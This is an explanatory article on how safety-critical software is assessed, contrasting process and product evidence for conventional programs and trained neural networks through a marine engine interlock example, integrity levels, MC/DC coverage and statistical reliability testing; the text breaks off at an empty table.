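# Judging software by how it was made and by what it does: assessing conventional and trained systems

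## The two questions an assessor asks, and what changes when software is trained

Software assessment is the examination of a program, usually by someone outside the team that wrote it, to establish whether people can rely on it for a stated use. It matters most where a fault could injure someone or wreck expensive equipment, as in engine controllers, medical instruments and aircraft. Assessors in these fields ask two questions about any software, which Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997) state in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* as "was the system built using sound engineering principles?" and "does this system perform to specification?"

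An assessor answers the first question through process assessment, which means judging whether the developers used sound, controlled and documented methods. The evidence includes plans, design records and test logs. The second question calls for product assessment, which means judging whether the finished software behaves as its specification requires. The specification is the statement, fixed before acceptance, of what the software must do and how well. The evidence for product assessment is how the software behaves when somebody runs it.

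Both questions arose from assessing programs that people write line by line. Since the 1990s assessors have also had to ask them about trained systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data and not from an algorithm written for the task. The questions apply easily enough to these systems, but the methods for answering them carry over only in part.

### Why Lloyd's Register commissioned the work

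Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks ships against them. It has offered certification since 1760. In 1994 its ship division still earned 57% of its income, but it also had clients in the chemical, oil, transport and software industries. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a master's thesis written for the project, describes two services that the society's software assessors sold. One was certification, which could end in a certificate. The other was called assurance, and in it the assessors told a client whether a system suited a particular use. More generally, assurance means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The assessors' quality criteria dealt mainly with process, so they could become hard to apply if developers stopped working in the way the criteria assumed.

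Neural networks, models that learn a task from examples, threatened this. Commercial applications had existed for five to ten years, and pilot studies were under way on naval vessels and car ignition. Paven says openly that Lloyd's Register saw a new market and wanted the advantage of being the first to offer assessment in it. It also saw that most of its usual methods no longer covered every aspect of a system's safety. If a system failed under the very conditions for which Lloyd's Register had certified it, the society could lose its credibility and be held liable. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that a key limit on industrial adoption was the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use.

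Lloyd's Register had not mastered the technology, so it asked the Neural Computing Research Group at Aston University for guidelines that software assessors could use without being specialists in neural networks. The project was planned to last three years. Paven's thesis covers the first year. Fischer's thesis (1997), also titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, covers the second. Fischer studied the data more closely and included the sections of the guidelines that he had revised.

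The researchers considered only two common types of network, applied to two kinds of task, sorting cases into classes and predicting a continuous quantity. They estimated that this covered 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. They left out special hardware and models that keep adjusting themselves after installation, and the first guidelines did not cover networks that act directly as controllers. Their conclusions therefore concern networks whose parameters stay fixed after training, and the networks were very small by present standards.

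The market did arrive. Bureau Veritas, a classification society that rivals Lloyd's Register, published its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* in 2025. Lloyd's Register tested a trained computer-vision system on a small container ship during a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta, according to Marine Link's *Lloyd's Register Live Trials Orca AI's Navigation Technology Onboard Vessel* (2026).

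### How training produces behaviour

Inductive training starts from a general model, in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a collection of examples. Each example pairs input values with the target value the model should produce from them. In a multi-layer perceptron, the most common type of network at the time of the project, the inputs feed a layer of "hidden" nodes. Each hidden node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output nodes then form weighted sums of the hidden nodes' values. With enough hidden nodes, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But as Paven points out, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not how to find them.

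Finding them is the job of training. The developer chooses an error function, which condenses the gap between predictions and targets into one number. A usual choice for continuous quantities is the sum of squares:

E(w) = Σₙ [tₙ − y(xₙ; w)]²

Here xₙ is the input of the nth example, tₙ its recorded target, and y(xₙ; w) the network's prediction when its weights have the values w. An optimisation algorithm starts from initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce E. Because E depends on the weights in a complicated way, the algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that gives a lower E than all nearby sets but a higher E than some set further away. The resulting network may fail to meet its specification even though nobody has made a programming mistake, and reading the code would not reveal the fault.

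A very low error can be a bad sign too. Real measurements contain noise, so Paven writes target = h(input) + ε, where h is the underlying relationship the developer wants and ε is the noise. A network that reproduces its training examples perfectly has learned the noise along with the relationship. This is called overfitting, and it usually harms generalisation, the ability to give good answers for inputs that were not among the training examples.

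Paven illustrates the point with three fits to one simple problem. A complex model passed exactly through every training point, with zero training error, but it swung widely between the points and sometimes missed fresh test points badly. A simpler model fitted the training points less well, but its test error was much smaller than the complex model's and not much above its own training error. Paven then gave the complex model more training points, and it outperformed the simple one within the range they covered. Complexity therefore becomes a defect when there is too little data to constrain it. An assessor can learn almost nothing about whether a network will work from its fit to its training data alone.

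### One marine engine, modelled twice

Nabney and colleagues explain the contrast with conventional programming through a single task, building a software model of a marine engine.

One engineer works out the physical processes in the engine, derives equations from them and writes a program that solves the equations. In principle, this engineer can do all of this without an engine. *Low Latency Stand Alone Compute-Efficient Forecasting of Marine Engine Time Series Data* (2026) describes the idealised cycle of a marine diesel: compression heats the air past the fuel's ignition point, the fuel burns at nearly constant pressure while the piston moves, the gases expand and do work, and the waste heat leaves with the exhaust. An assessor can follow this engineer's reasoning from end to end, checking whether constant pressure is a fair assumption for this engine, whether the engineer derived the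 equation correctly, which lines of code implement it, and which test exercises those lines. Traceability is the documented link from each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it.

Another engineer records measurements from a running engine and trains a network until it reproduces the relationships in the records. The software need not include an equation for combustion. The program that runs the network would be the same for a different task, and only the weights are specific to this engine. An assessor can print out every weight but learn little from them, because people find such parameters far harder to interpret than source code. Nabney and colleagues conclude that a trained system must be assessed statistically.

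An assessor can still inspect a good deal. Under the guidelines that Fischer printed, the developers must document where the data came from and how much control they had over its collection. Control is difficult with engines and industrial plant, because operators try to keep them running steadily and so seldom produce records of a failure. The developers must also justify their error function, state their rule for stopping training and record every random value needed to reproduce the result. Tests must trace back to the requirements and the design, as for any program. The training software is ordinary code, comparable to a compiler, and an assessor can examine it by existing methods.

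A trained network can be more accurate than a model built from physical equations. Mohd Noor, Mamat and Ahmed (2018), in *Comparative study of artificial neural network and mathematical model*, compared the two approaches on marine diesel performance. The network's mean errors ranged from 1.57% to 9.32%, and the mathematical model's from 4.06% to 28.35%. They called the network both more accurate and more reliable. The errors support the claim about accuracy, but they don't establish reliability in an assessor's sense, because average agreement with experimental measurements does not show what the network will do in conditions that nobody measured. In those conditions, physical laws constrain the mathematical model but not the network, though the equations may be too rigid to follow changes in the engine's surroundings.

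In practice, engineers combine the two approaches. Nabney and colleagues concede that modelling a complex real system nearly always requires some measurements from it, if only to calibrate and validate the equations. More recent work mixes the methods deliberately. In *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels*, Altan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) built empirical formulas into a network and tested it on data from four cargo vessels. It had lower errors than either the formulas or a plain network. *Development of Modeling Approach for Performance Evaluation of Marine Diesel Engines*, from TU Delft, describes adding physical equations to the error function, so that training takes account of physics as well as fit. An assessor of such a hybrid has to check how the formulas were derived as well as the data and training.

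### Three changes to the development life cycle

Assessing a development process requires an account of how development should proceed, which a life-cycle model provides. For a neural network, Nabney and colleagues propose six stages: problem definition, data collection, preliminary data analysis, model development, integration with other software, and operation and maintenance. A conventional software engineer would recognise most of these stages. Nabney and colleagues trace the main differences from conventional development to three causes.

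The developers cannot write a precise functional specification at the start, because if they knew the exact function they could program it. Nabney and colleagues advise using neural networks only for problems where an efficient algorithm is impossible or impractical, such as understanding speech or reading handwriting. The developers can, however, set an aim and a measure of success early on. One of Paven's examples is to recognise handwritten characters with an error probability of at most 1%. An assessor can test against that target, but it does not specify how any particular character should be classified.

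Data also brings work that has no real equivalent in conventional programming. Developers have to collect it, check it for gaps and corrupt values, and convert it into a form the network can learn from. Nabney and colleagues, citing British government guidelines from 1994, report that collection and pre-processing can take up to 40% of development time. They treat the data as part of the "program", subject to the same control as other project documents, because altering a training file and retraining the network may change its behaviour just as editing code would.

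Finally, iteration is unavoidable. In 1996 Paven knew of no technique for predicting a network's accuracy before testing it, and he called development a process of trial and error. Developers train simple models as benchmarks, try more complex ones, find that they have too little data of some kind and go back to collect more. An assessor can therefore no longer assume that a return to an earlier stage indicates a badly run project. An unrecorded return still does, because without a record no one can tell which data, model and random starting values produced the network submitted for approval.

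Regulators still face these differences. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, lists "data-driven behaviour" and "lifecycle differences" first among its AI assurance challenges.

### How far the project thought the old questions would go

The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines keep both questions. The assessor checks that the developers built the network in a controlled and planned way, and that it has passed its tests and complies with its specification. Nabney and colleagues hold that neither check is sufficient alone. A well-run project can still produce a network that performs badly, and good test results mean little if the developers chose the test cases carelessly or let them leak into training. Paven concludes that a network that has passed proper tests after rigorous development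 very likely complies with its specification.

From two case studies, a sleep monitor already in use and an engine-management prototype, Nabney and colleagues suggest that assessors should be able to verify and validate a methodically developed and properly tested network about as effectively as conventional software. Paven had gone further in a thesis the year before, expecting the result to be "at least as stringent". The later wording is easier to defend, because two assessments, one of them of an unfinished project, are weak support for a general claim. The assessments showed that the guidelines were workable, but not that approved systems later proved safe. Matching conventional software is also a modest standard, since formal proof of correctness is generally impractical there too.

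Beyond its case studies, the paper argues that a neural network's statistical character might even help in writing a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually write safety cases in terms of a limit on the probability of failure, and a neural network is a statistical model that makes probabilistic predictions. But Nabney and colleagues admit that some of their rules have no quantitative test. For those rules, an assessor can only check that the developers followed accepted rules of thumb, which they call undesirable for applications at the highest integrity levels, the grades reserved for software whose failure would do most harm. They also know of few useful tests, if any, for weaknesses in the data, which is a serious gap when the system's behaviour comes from the data.

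Later writers did not all agree with them. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, still found a "complete absence of analytical certification methods", and said that safety-critical applications typically restricted networks to an advisory role, if they used them at all. Kurd and Kelly wanted analysis, whereas the Aston project had offered statistics and good practice, so the two papers can both be right about the facts while differing over how much assurance a highly dependable role requires. DNV (2026), another assurance company with a long history in shipping, is closer to the 1997 position. It regards the proven methods of safety-critical industries as a robust starting point for AI, but considers a one-time assessment insufficient because AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component. Nabney and colleagues had already included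 continued validation, and retraining where necessary, in the last stage of their life cycle.

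## Assessing a conventional program

Software can injure people only when something acts on its output, so an assessor starts with the machine and the harm it could do. The assessor then works through the requirements and the design to particular lines of code and the tests that run them. Suppose a ship's engine has an interlock, a device that stops a machine when it is unsafe to run. This interlock cuts off the fuel if the lubricating oil loses pressure while the engine is running above idling speed, or if somebody presses the emergency stop.

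### From a hazard to an integrity level

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes how engineers usually arrive at safety requirements. They first define the system, its functions and its surroundings. They then identify the hazards and record them in a log, which they keep up to date while the system is in use. For each hazard, they estimate how likely and severe the consequences are, then write requirements that would reduce the risk by the necessary amount.

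One entry in the engine's log would be loss of lubrication at speed, because an overheated bearing can ignite the oil mist in the crankcase. Suppose the engineers expect the oil pressure to fail once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion from this cause at most once in 2,000 years. If every unprotected loss of pressure caused an explosion, the interlock could fail in at most one of every 200 losses of pressure. This is the limit on its failure probability, the chance that it fails on one demand. For equipment that works continuously, such as a speed governor, engineers instead use the chance of a dangerous failure in one hour.

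An integrity level converts the figure into a grade that determines how rigorous development and assessment must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Habli and colleagues reproduce the limits below from the 1998 edition.

| Level | Failure probability on one demand | Probability of a dangerous failure in one hour |
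|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One failure in 200 demands is 5 × 10⁻³, which puts the interlock in SIL 2. The figure applies to the complete safety function, from pressure sensor to fuel valve, so the engineers must divide it among the components. A component that serves several functions must meet the highest level that any of them requires, unless the developers can show that they have kept the functions separate. If the engine maker runs the interlock and a fuel-consumption display on one processor, it must either develop the display to SIL 2 or prove that the display cannot disturb the interlock.

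Dividing up a failure probability works well enough for valves, because they corrode and wear, and industry keeps records of how often they fail. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, which take effect whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. Engineers call such failures systematic. Nobody can measure very low software failure rates before release, so under the standards the integrity level determines how carefully people must develop the software.

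### How the demands grow with the level

Civil aviation assigns airborne software a level based on the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft. The current standard, DO-178C, replaced the 1992 version, DO-178B, in December 2011. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, the guidance contains objectives for each part of the development, activities that achieve them, and records that serve as evidence. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts this route to certification. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants are to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts these objectives as follows.

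| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |

The number of objectives rises most steeply between Levels D and C, where it more than doubles. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it takes more extra work than that difference suggests, because at the higher levels people independent of the developers must check more of the results and the tests must exercise the code more thoroughly. Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that its tests have exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement. Level B also requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false, and Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which examines each condition inside a decision.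 In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby uses the MC/DC requirement as an example of a precise technique that a standard assigns to a level on qualitative judgement.

Rapita Systems also lists a failure rate beside each level, 10⁻⁹ for Level A. That number is a target for the system on the aircraft, not a measurement of the software. Habli and colleagues quote the warning in DO-178B that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An assessor who has confirmed all 71 objectives therefore knows that the developers did much demanding work, but does not know how often the program will fail.

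### One requirement, from the page to the code

The engine's developers now need a requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. They might write: "The interlock shall cut off the fuel within half a second if oil pressure is below 2.0 bar and the engine is above idling speed, or if an operator presses the emergency stop." This requirement, R7, has the conditions A (low oil pressure), B (speed above idle) and C (stop button pressed), and the interlock must act when "(A and B) or C" is true.

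The brackets matter because a hurried programmer could read the English sentence as "A and (B or C)", and the emergency stop would then work only when the oil pressure was low. An assessor looks for this kind of ambiguity before looking at any code, because a tester who misreads the sentence the same way will write tests that confirm the misreading.

In the design, the developers decide how the three signals reach the processor and which module combines them. These decisions can create new hazards. If the processor reads a broken wire from the pressure sensor as a normal signal, the interlock will stay idle when the crew needs it. The developers then have to add a derived requirement, one that arises from a design decision rather than from the original hazard. For instance, they could require the program to treat a lost signal as low pressure. The assessor checks that they recorded the new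 hazard in the hazard log as well as changing the design.

The decision itself needs one line of code:

`cut_fuel = (oil_low and above_idle) or stop_pressed`

For R7, the traceability record would name the requirement, the design module, this line and the tests that check it. An assessor can follow the record forwards from the requirement or backwards from the code. If the forward trail stops before the code, the developers may have forgotten to implement something. If it stops before the tests, nobody has shown that the code works. Working backwards, the assessor may find code that leads to no requirement. Suppose the module also contains a maintenance override, which a programmer added so that technicians could run the engine with the oil drained. The override might work perfectly, but no requirement mentions it, so nobody has considered in the hazard analysis what happens if a technician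 leaves it switched on at sea.

### Four tests out of eight

Three true-or-false conditions give eight input combinations. To achieve MC/DC, a tester must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Four combinations are enough for the interlock.

| Test | A: oil pressure low | B: above idling speed | C: stop pressed | Cut off the fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
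| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the oil pressure, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for engine speed, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the stop button. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. The reduction is small for three conditions, but ten conditions would need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

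Weaker kinds of coverage can be achieved here without testing the emergency stop. Test 1 alone runs the line of code, so it achieves full statement coverage. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both ways, but nobody presses the emergency stop in either test. A coverage tool that checked individual conditions would report that C had never been true, and the assessor would know that a broken stop button could have passed both tests.

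A condition that the tests never exercise can also reveal a fault in the requirements or the code. If the programmer had built the maintenance override into the decision, all four tests would pass with the override switched off, and the coverage report would show a fourth condition that never changed. The developers would have to explain whether they had omitted a test, omitted a requirement or left in code that nobody wanted. The trace and the coverage report would each reveal the override independently, so one could catch it if the other was prepared carelessly.

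However, coverage measures only code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the stop button, a tool could report complete coverage of the two remaining conditions. Test 4 would catch the omission, because the tester derived its expected result from R7 and not from the code.

Even complete MC/DC with every test passing does not prove that the line is right. If the brackets are in the wrong place, so that the code reads "A and (B or C)", the same four tests still give the expected answers and achieve MC/DC for the faulty code. Yet the emergency stop does nothing while the oil pressure is normal. A fifth test, in which somebody presses the button with normal pressure and the engine idling, would expose the fault. A sensible tester would include it because R7 lets the operator stop the engine at any time. Coverage is therefore best used to find gaps in tests that people have designed from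 the requirements, and is a poor basis for designing them. It also requires a written decision to cover, which a neural network does not have.

R7 also requires more than correct logic. The tester must try pressures just above and below 2.0 bar, because a program with the threshold mistyped as 0.2 would pass all five tests if the tester simulated low pressure with a reading of zero. Someone must also time the response. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) lists attributes used to justify a programmable system in a British nuclear plant, including function, timing, accuracy, availability, detection of internal faults, tolerance of abnormal inputs, and recovery from failure. An assessor can use such a list to find behaviour that the developers forgot to specify.

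### An independent look at the finished program

So far, the developers have supplied nearly all the evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects people independent of the supplier to examine a computer-based safety system before a nuclear operator relies on it. This arrangement is known in Britain as the two-legged approach, and its legs are "production excellence" and independent "confidence-building".

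For production excellence, the developers must follow accepted technical standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, last revised January 2020) also specifies who should do some of this work. People who took no part in the specification or design should verify each phase of production and validate the complete system before installation. After installation, people who took no part in specifying, designing or making the system should devise a demonstration that it works with the plant.

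For confidence-building, a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software, how the suppliers designed and produced it, and the whole test programme. Each leg therefore includes both process and product assessment, and the legs differ in who does the work. For the engine interlock, the independent team might use static analysis, which examines code without running it, if the manufacturer had relied mainly on tests. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for its inspectors, recommends such dissimilar methods wherever reasonably practicable. It also calls for the team to work on the final delivered product, after the manufacturer has finished its own checks.

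Because of this timing, any faults the independent team finds have already got past the manufacturer's methods. If the team finds a significant number, the operator must correct them, go back over the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. For example, a team that found the misplaced bracket in the interlock would want to know who had reviewed that line and what else that person had reviewed.

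Inspectors may also find a weakness in the production process. The operator then has to compensate with work aimed at that weakness, and cannot count the same work again as independent confidence-building. If the operator used static analysis to make up for poor code reviews, the independent team would need a suitably different method, or at least a different tool. ONR allows strength in one leg to reduce what it asks of the other, but both have to be sound.

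The regulator has changed the wording over the years. In the 2006 edition, which Guerra and Sheridan quote, the principle named production excellence and confidence-building. The 2014 principle, ESS.27, specifies only "compliance with appropriate standards and practices throughout the software development lifecycle", and the names of the legs appear in the paragraphs that explain it. In July 2026 ONR (2026) put a complete revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* out for consultation, aiming to publish the final text by the end of the year. Principle EDS.21 in this draft specifies "appropriate measures" to manage the risk of systematic faults. The draft drops the label "production excellence" but keeps most of its substance, including the call for recognised standards, a quality management system and independent assessment of both the production process and the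 resulting design. The lists of required checks are much shorter, so inspectors would depend more on supporting guidance for the details.

The decision after the reviews need not be a plain yes or no. If the evidence for the interlock does not support a claim of one failure in 200 demands, an assessor could accept a weaker claim of one in 20. The owner could then add a mechanical pressure switch that fails no more than once in ten demands. Together, the interlock and switch would meet the original target, provided that nothing could disable both at once. The nuclear regulator, ONR, reasons similarly about more demanding targets. In its 2023 guide, ONR treats one failure in 10,000 demands, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, as the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Where an operator needs diverse systems for the most important safety functions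 and one of them is computer-based, ONR wants another that is not.

### When the records are missing

The procedure so far assumes that the developers kept good records and will show them, but operators often buy equipment for which neither is true. Guerra and Sheridan work for Adelard, a consultancy that justifies such equipment for British nuclear plants. They describe cases that require only modest reliability, where one failure in 10 or 100 demands is acceptable. Their examples, which they made by modifying and merging real assessments, show how experienced assessors judge a case but include no measurements of how the approved devices later performed.

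Many of the problems concern smart instruments, which are sensors with their own processors and software. Manufacturers sell them to every kind of industry and rarely develop them to nuclear standards. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* describes two ways of judging how a manufacturer developed such a device. Assessors can review the development records or rely on an existing certificate, for instance under IEC 61508. An old or obscure instrument may have no certificate and few records.

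In one situation that Guerra and Sheridan describe, the instrument has been on the market for many years. Its developers followed what was good practice 20 years ago, but their methods fall short of current standards, some of the documents have disappeared, and the people who could explain them have left. The instrument may be perfectly good, but it will do badly in an assessment of its development process. Guerra and Sheridan suggest basing part of the case on claims about its behaviour: that it performs its function, responds in time and copes with abnormal inputs. Evidence can come from static analysis, from black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, and from the faults that users have reported over years of service. This approach seems reasonable for modest requirements, though its strength depends on whether users ran the instrument in comparable conditions and would have noticed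 and reported failures.

Another instrument lacks much the same documents, but this time because its developers worked haphazardly, did little planned verification and did not keep their versions under control. At first the assessor may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Guerra and Sheridan say that a more general understanding of how the developers worked will usually distinguish them, because it shows whether the developers attempted a disciplined process at all.

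The distinction matters for configuration management, which means controlling which versions of the code, documents and test results belong together. Suppose a laboratory tests the ship's interlock thoroughly and every test passes. The next day an engineer corrects a timing fault, retypes the decision with the bracket in the wrong place and saves the program under the same name. The factory installs that file. The laboratory's report is accurate, but it describes a different program from the one on the ship. Years of trouble-free service can mislead in the same way if they were spread across half a dozen unrecorded versions.

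The assessor has to establish which program the manufacturer delivers, test that program, and be able to repeat both steps whenever the manufacturer changes it. More tests of an unidentified version are no substitute. Guerra and Sheridan conclude that doubt about the process may be enough to jeopardise an otherwise promising case about the product. In their view, any product assessment requires at least an understanding of the process the developers followed and confidence in their configuration management.

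The remaining situations show that judging software by how it was made and judging it by what it does can each help the other. When a plant replaces old equipment "like for like", those involved tend to see little need for written requirements, though new technology nearly always brings new ones. A process standard gives the assessor grounds to insist that somebody document how the new device connects to the plant. When the assessment starts during development, meeting the standard also produces documents that strengthen the later argument about the product.

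An assessor cannot examine how the makers of an ordinary PC running Windows developed it. Adelard's method for such components starts from hazard analysis. The assessors ask how the PC could fail, including by responding too slowly, and what would happen in the plant if it did. They then look for safeguards around it, which may be changes to the design or, where no technical remedy exists, instructions to the staff. Guerra and Sheridan report that the method also identified requirements for the whole system that a check against a standard could easily have missed.

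### How product and process evidence support each other

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue in *On Software Certification* that certification should put the product first. Their example is a baby walker, which a laboratory certifies by performing precisely defined tests on the walker itself and measuring the results. Most branches of engineering certify their products this way, but software certification concentrates on the development process. They want software tests specific to each domain, and even to each product. Rushby describes the prevailing attitude as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He sees little evidence to show which methods work, or that applying more of them produces better software.

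A product argument addresses the hazard directly. For the interlock, the claim would be that the engine cannot keep running at speed without oil pressure, and the evidence would be the logic, the tests and how the interlock handles a broken sensor wire. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) point out in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* that someone can write a process argument with little or no understanding of the technical design. It is hardly possible to write a product argument that way.

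In 2022 and 2023 Joyce and colleagues wrote an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beam. An assurance case works like a safety case but can support claims other than safety. The protection system had cost an estimated $200 million and guarded an investment of $4.75 billion. When CERN began to develop it in the 1990s, there was no specific published guidance it could have claimed to follow. The assurance case has more than 500 elements, and at each step Joyce and colleagues looked for doubts that could defeat the claim and tried to answer them. They found no previously unknown vulnerabilities, but they found gaps in the public documentation, and CERN's experts were particularly interested in the dependencies between subsystems that the argument revealed. The exercise shows that a detailed product argument is feasible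 for a very complex system. It is weaker evidence that such arguments improve decisions, since CERN had already trusted the system for nearly 15 years.

Process evidence provides support that a product argument cannot provide for itself. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with software for an air-to-air missile, where the hazard is a premature launch. The design uses two interlock components that work in different ways, so that one can prevent the launch if the other fails. An argument about this design bears directly on the chance of an accident, but the assessor still needs to believe that each component works. For that, the case relies on black-box tests and a mathematical analysis of each component's possible states.

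Habli and colleagues use facts about the process to justify trusting those results. They ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated and ran their tests systematically, and whether they recorded which test checks which requirement. The mathematical analysis needs similar support, because people make mistakes in proofs as well as in code. Process evidence used this way is much easier to defend than a general claim that good methods produce good software. Habli and colleagues consider it almost impossible to justify a link between such methods and a particular failure rate.

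Assessors should still use the standards rather than let each developer invent an argument. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises people who think compliance is enough, since the standards disagree with one another, but he also criticises people who write assurance cases and ignore the experience the standards contain. He considers it sensible to combine the two approaches. An assessor can start from the hazard, ask what the program must do to control it, and then require more rigour in the work whose results matter more to the argument. For the ship's engine, the assessor would need to check the log of which program the laboratory tested more closely than the minutes of the project's planning meetings.

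## How much each kind of evidence can show

The ship's owner in the last section would accept one failure of the engine interlock in every 200 losses of oil pressure. Suppose the independent team simulates losses of pressure on the finished interlock, and the interlock cuts off the fuel every time. How many successes does the team need before it can accept that the interlock meets the owner's limit?

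### Counting demands without a failure

If the interlock fails with probability p on each demand, it has a probability of 1 − p of surviving one demand and (1 − p)ⁿ of surviving n independent demands. The team sets p at the highest failure probability it would accept, then chooses n so that an interlock this bad would have only a small chance of passing. If C is the confidence the team wants, that chance can be at most 1 − C:

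(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the software fails on average no more than once in 200 demands, the team needs 598 demands without a failure. For one failure in 1,000, it needs 2,995. When the probability of failure per demand, p, is small, the number of demands needed is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples for assessors who work with IEC 61508.

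For equipment that works continuously, the chance of running t hours without a failure at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λt), so the team needs about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. Testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years with one copy of the system.

The 95% describes how often the test would reject an interlock that fails, on average, once in 200 demands. If the team tested many such interlocks, about one in 20 would get through all 598 demands without failing, and the team would wrongly accept those.

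If the interlock fails once, the team can still accept the claim, provided it has planned a longer test that allows one failure. If an interlock at the limit would fail m times on average during the test, the chance of seeing at most one failure is e^(−m)(1 + m). This falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so the test needs about 4.74/p demands.

| Claimed limit | No failure, 95% confidence | No failure, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
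|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 demands | 598 demands | 919 demands | about 950 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands | about 4,740 demands |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 5,300 years | 5,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 525,000 years | 541,000 years |

The team has to choose the longer test in advance. If it plans to stop after 598 demands without a failure but carries on to 950 when it sees one, a bad interlock gets two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting it rises from 5% to between 7% and 8%.

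The developers will want to correct the fault, and the corrected interlock is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse the new fault might be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the correction except by running the software for a long time without a failure. For a safety device, it seems prudent to restart the count from zero.

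### When the count applies

A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will give the same output each time. Running one simulated loss of pressure 598 times therefore adds almost nothing to running it once. The team has to draw its demands at random from those the engine will produce at sea, so that different speeds, rates of pressure loss and sensor faults each appear about as often as they really would.

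Ladkin and Littlewood set even stricter conditions. The inputs in the test or service record must have exactly the same distribution as those in future use, and the testers must detect every failure. The chance of failure must also stay constant and not depend on earlier demands. An interlock that returns to its starting state after every demand can meet this last condition, but many programs cannot.

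In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's scenarios, a client wants to use a real-time operating system for a SIL 3 function. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, and 30 million would be enough at 95% confidence. But the system's behaviour may depend on everything it has received since it started up, so each complete run from start-up to shut-down counts as a single input, and the same input will hardly ever occur twice. They cannot see how the client could show that future runs will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

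Small differences in operating conditions can make software fail. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Service records usually leave this mode out because it has nothing to do with normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination by accident, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

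Taken literally, the condition that inputs be identical would rule out nearly every service record. An assessor who relaxes it has to argue that the differences do not affect the function being assessed, and trouble-free operation, however long, cannot show this.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even under aviation's strict limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Large aircraft have many critical systems, which raises the chance further.

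In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could test a system against a limit like this before it entered service. Their example was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it failed. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure. Ten copies would shorten the wait to 114,155 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

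These figures differ from the 342,000 years in the table above because they answer different questions.

| Calculation | Failure rate per hour | Copies | What the time measures | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
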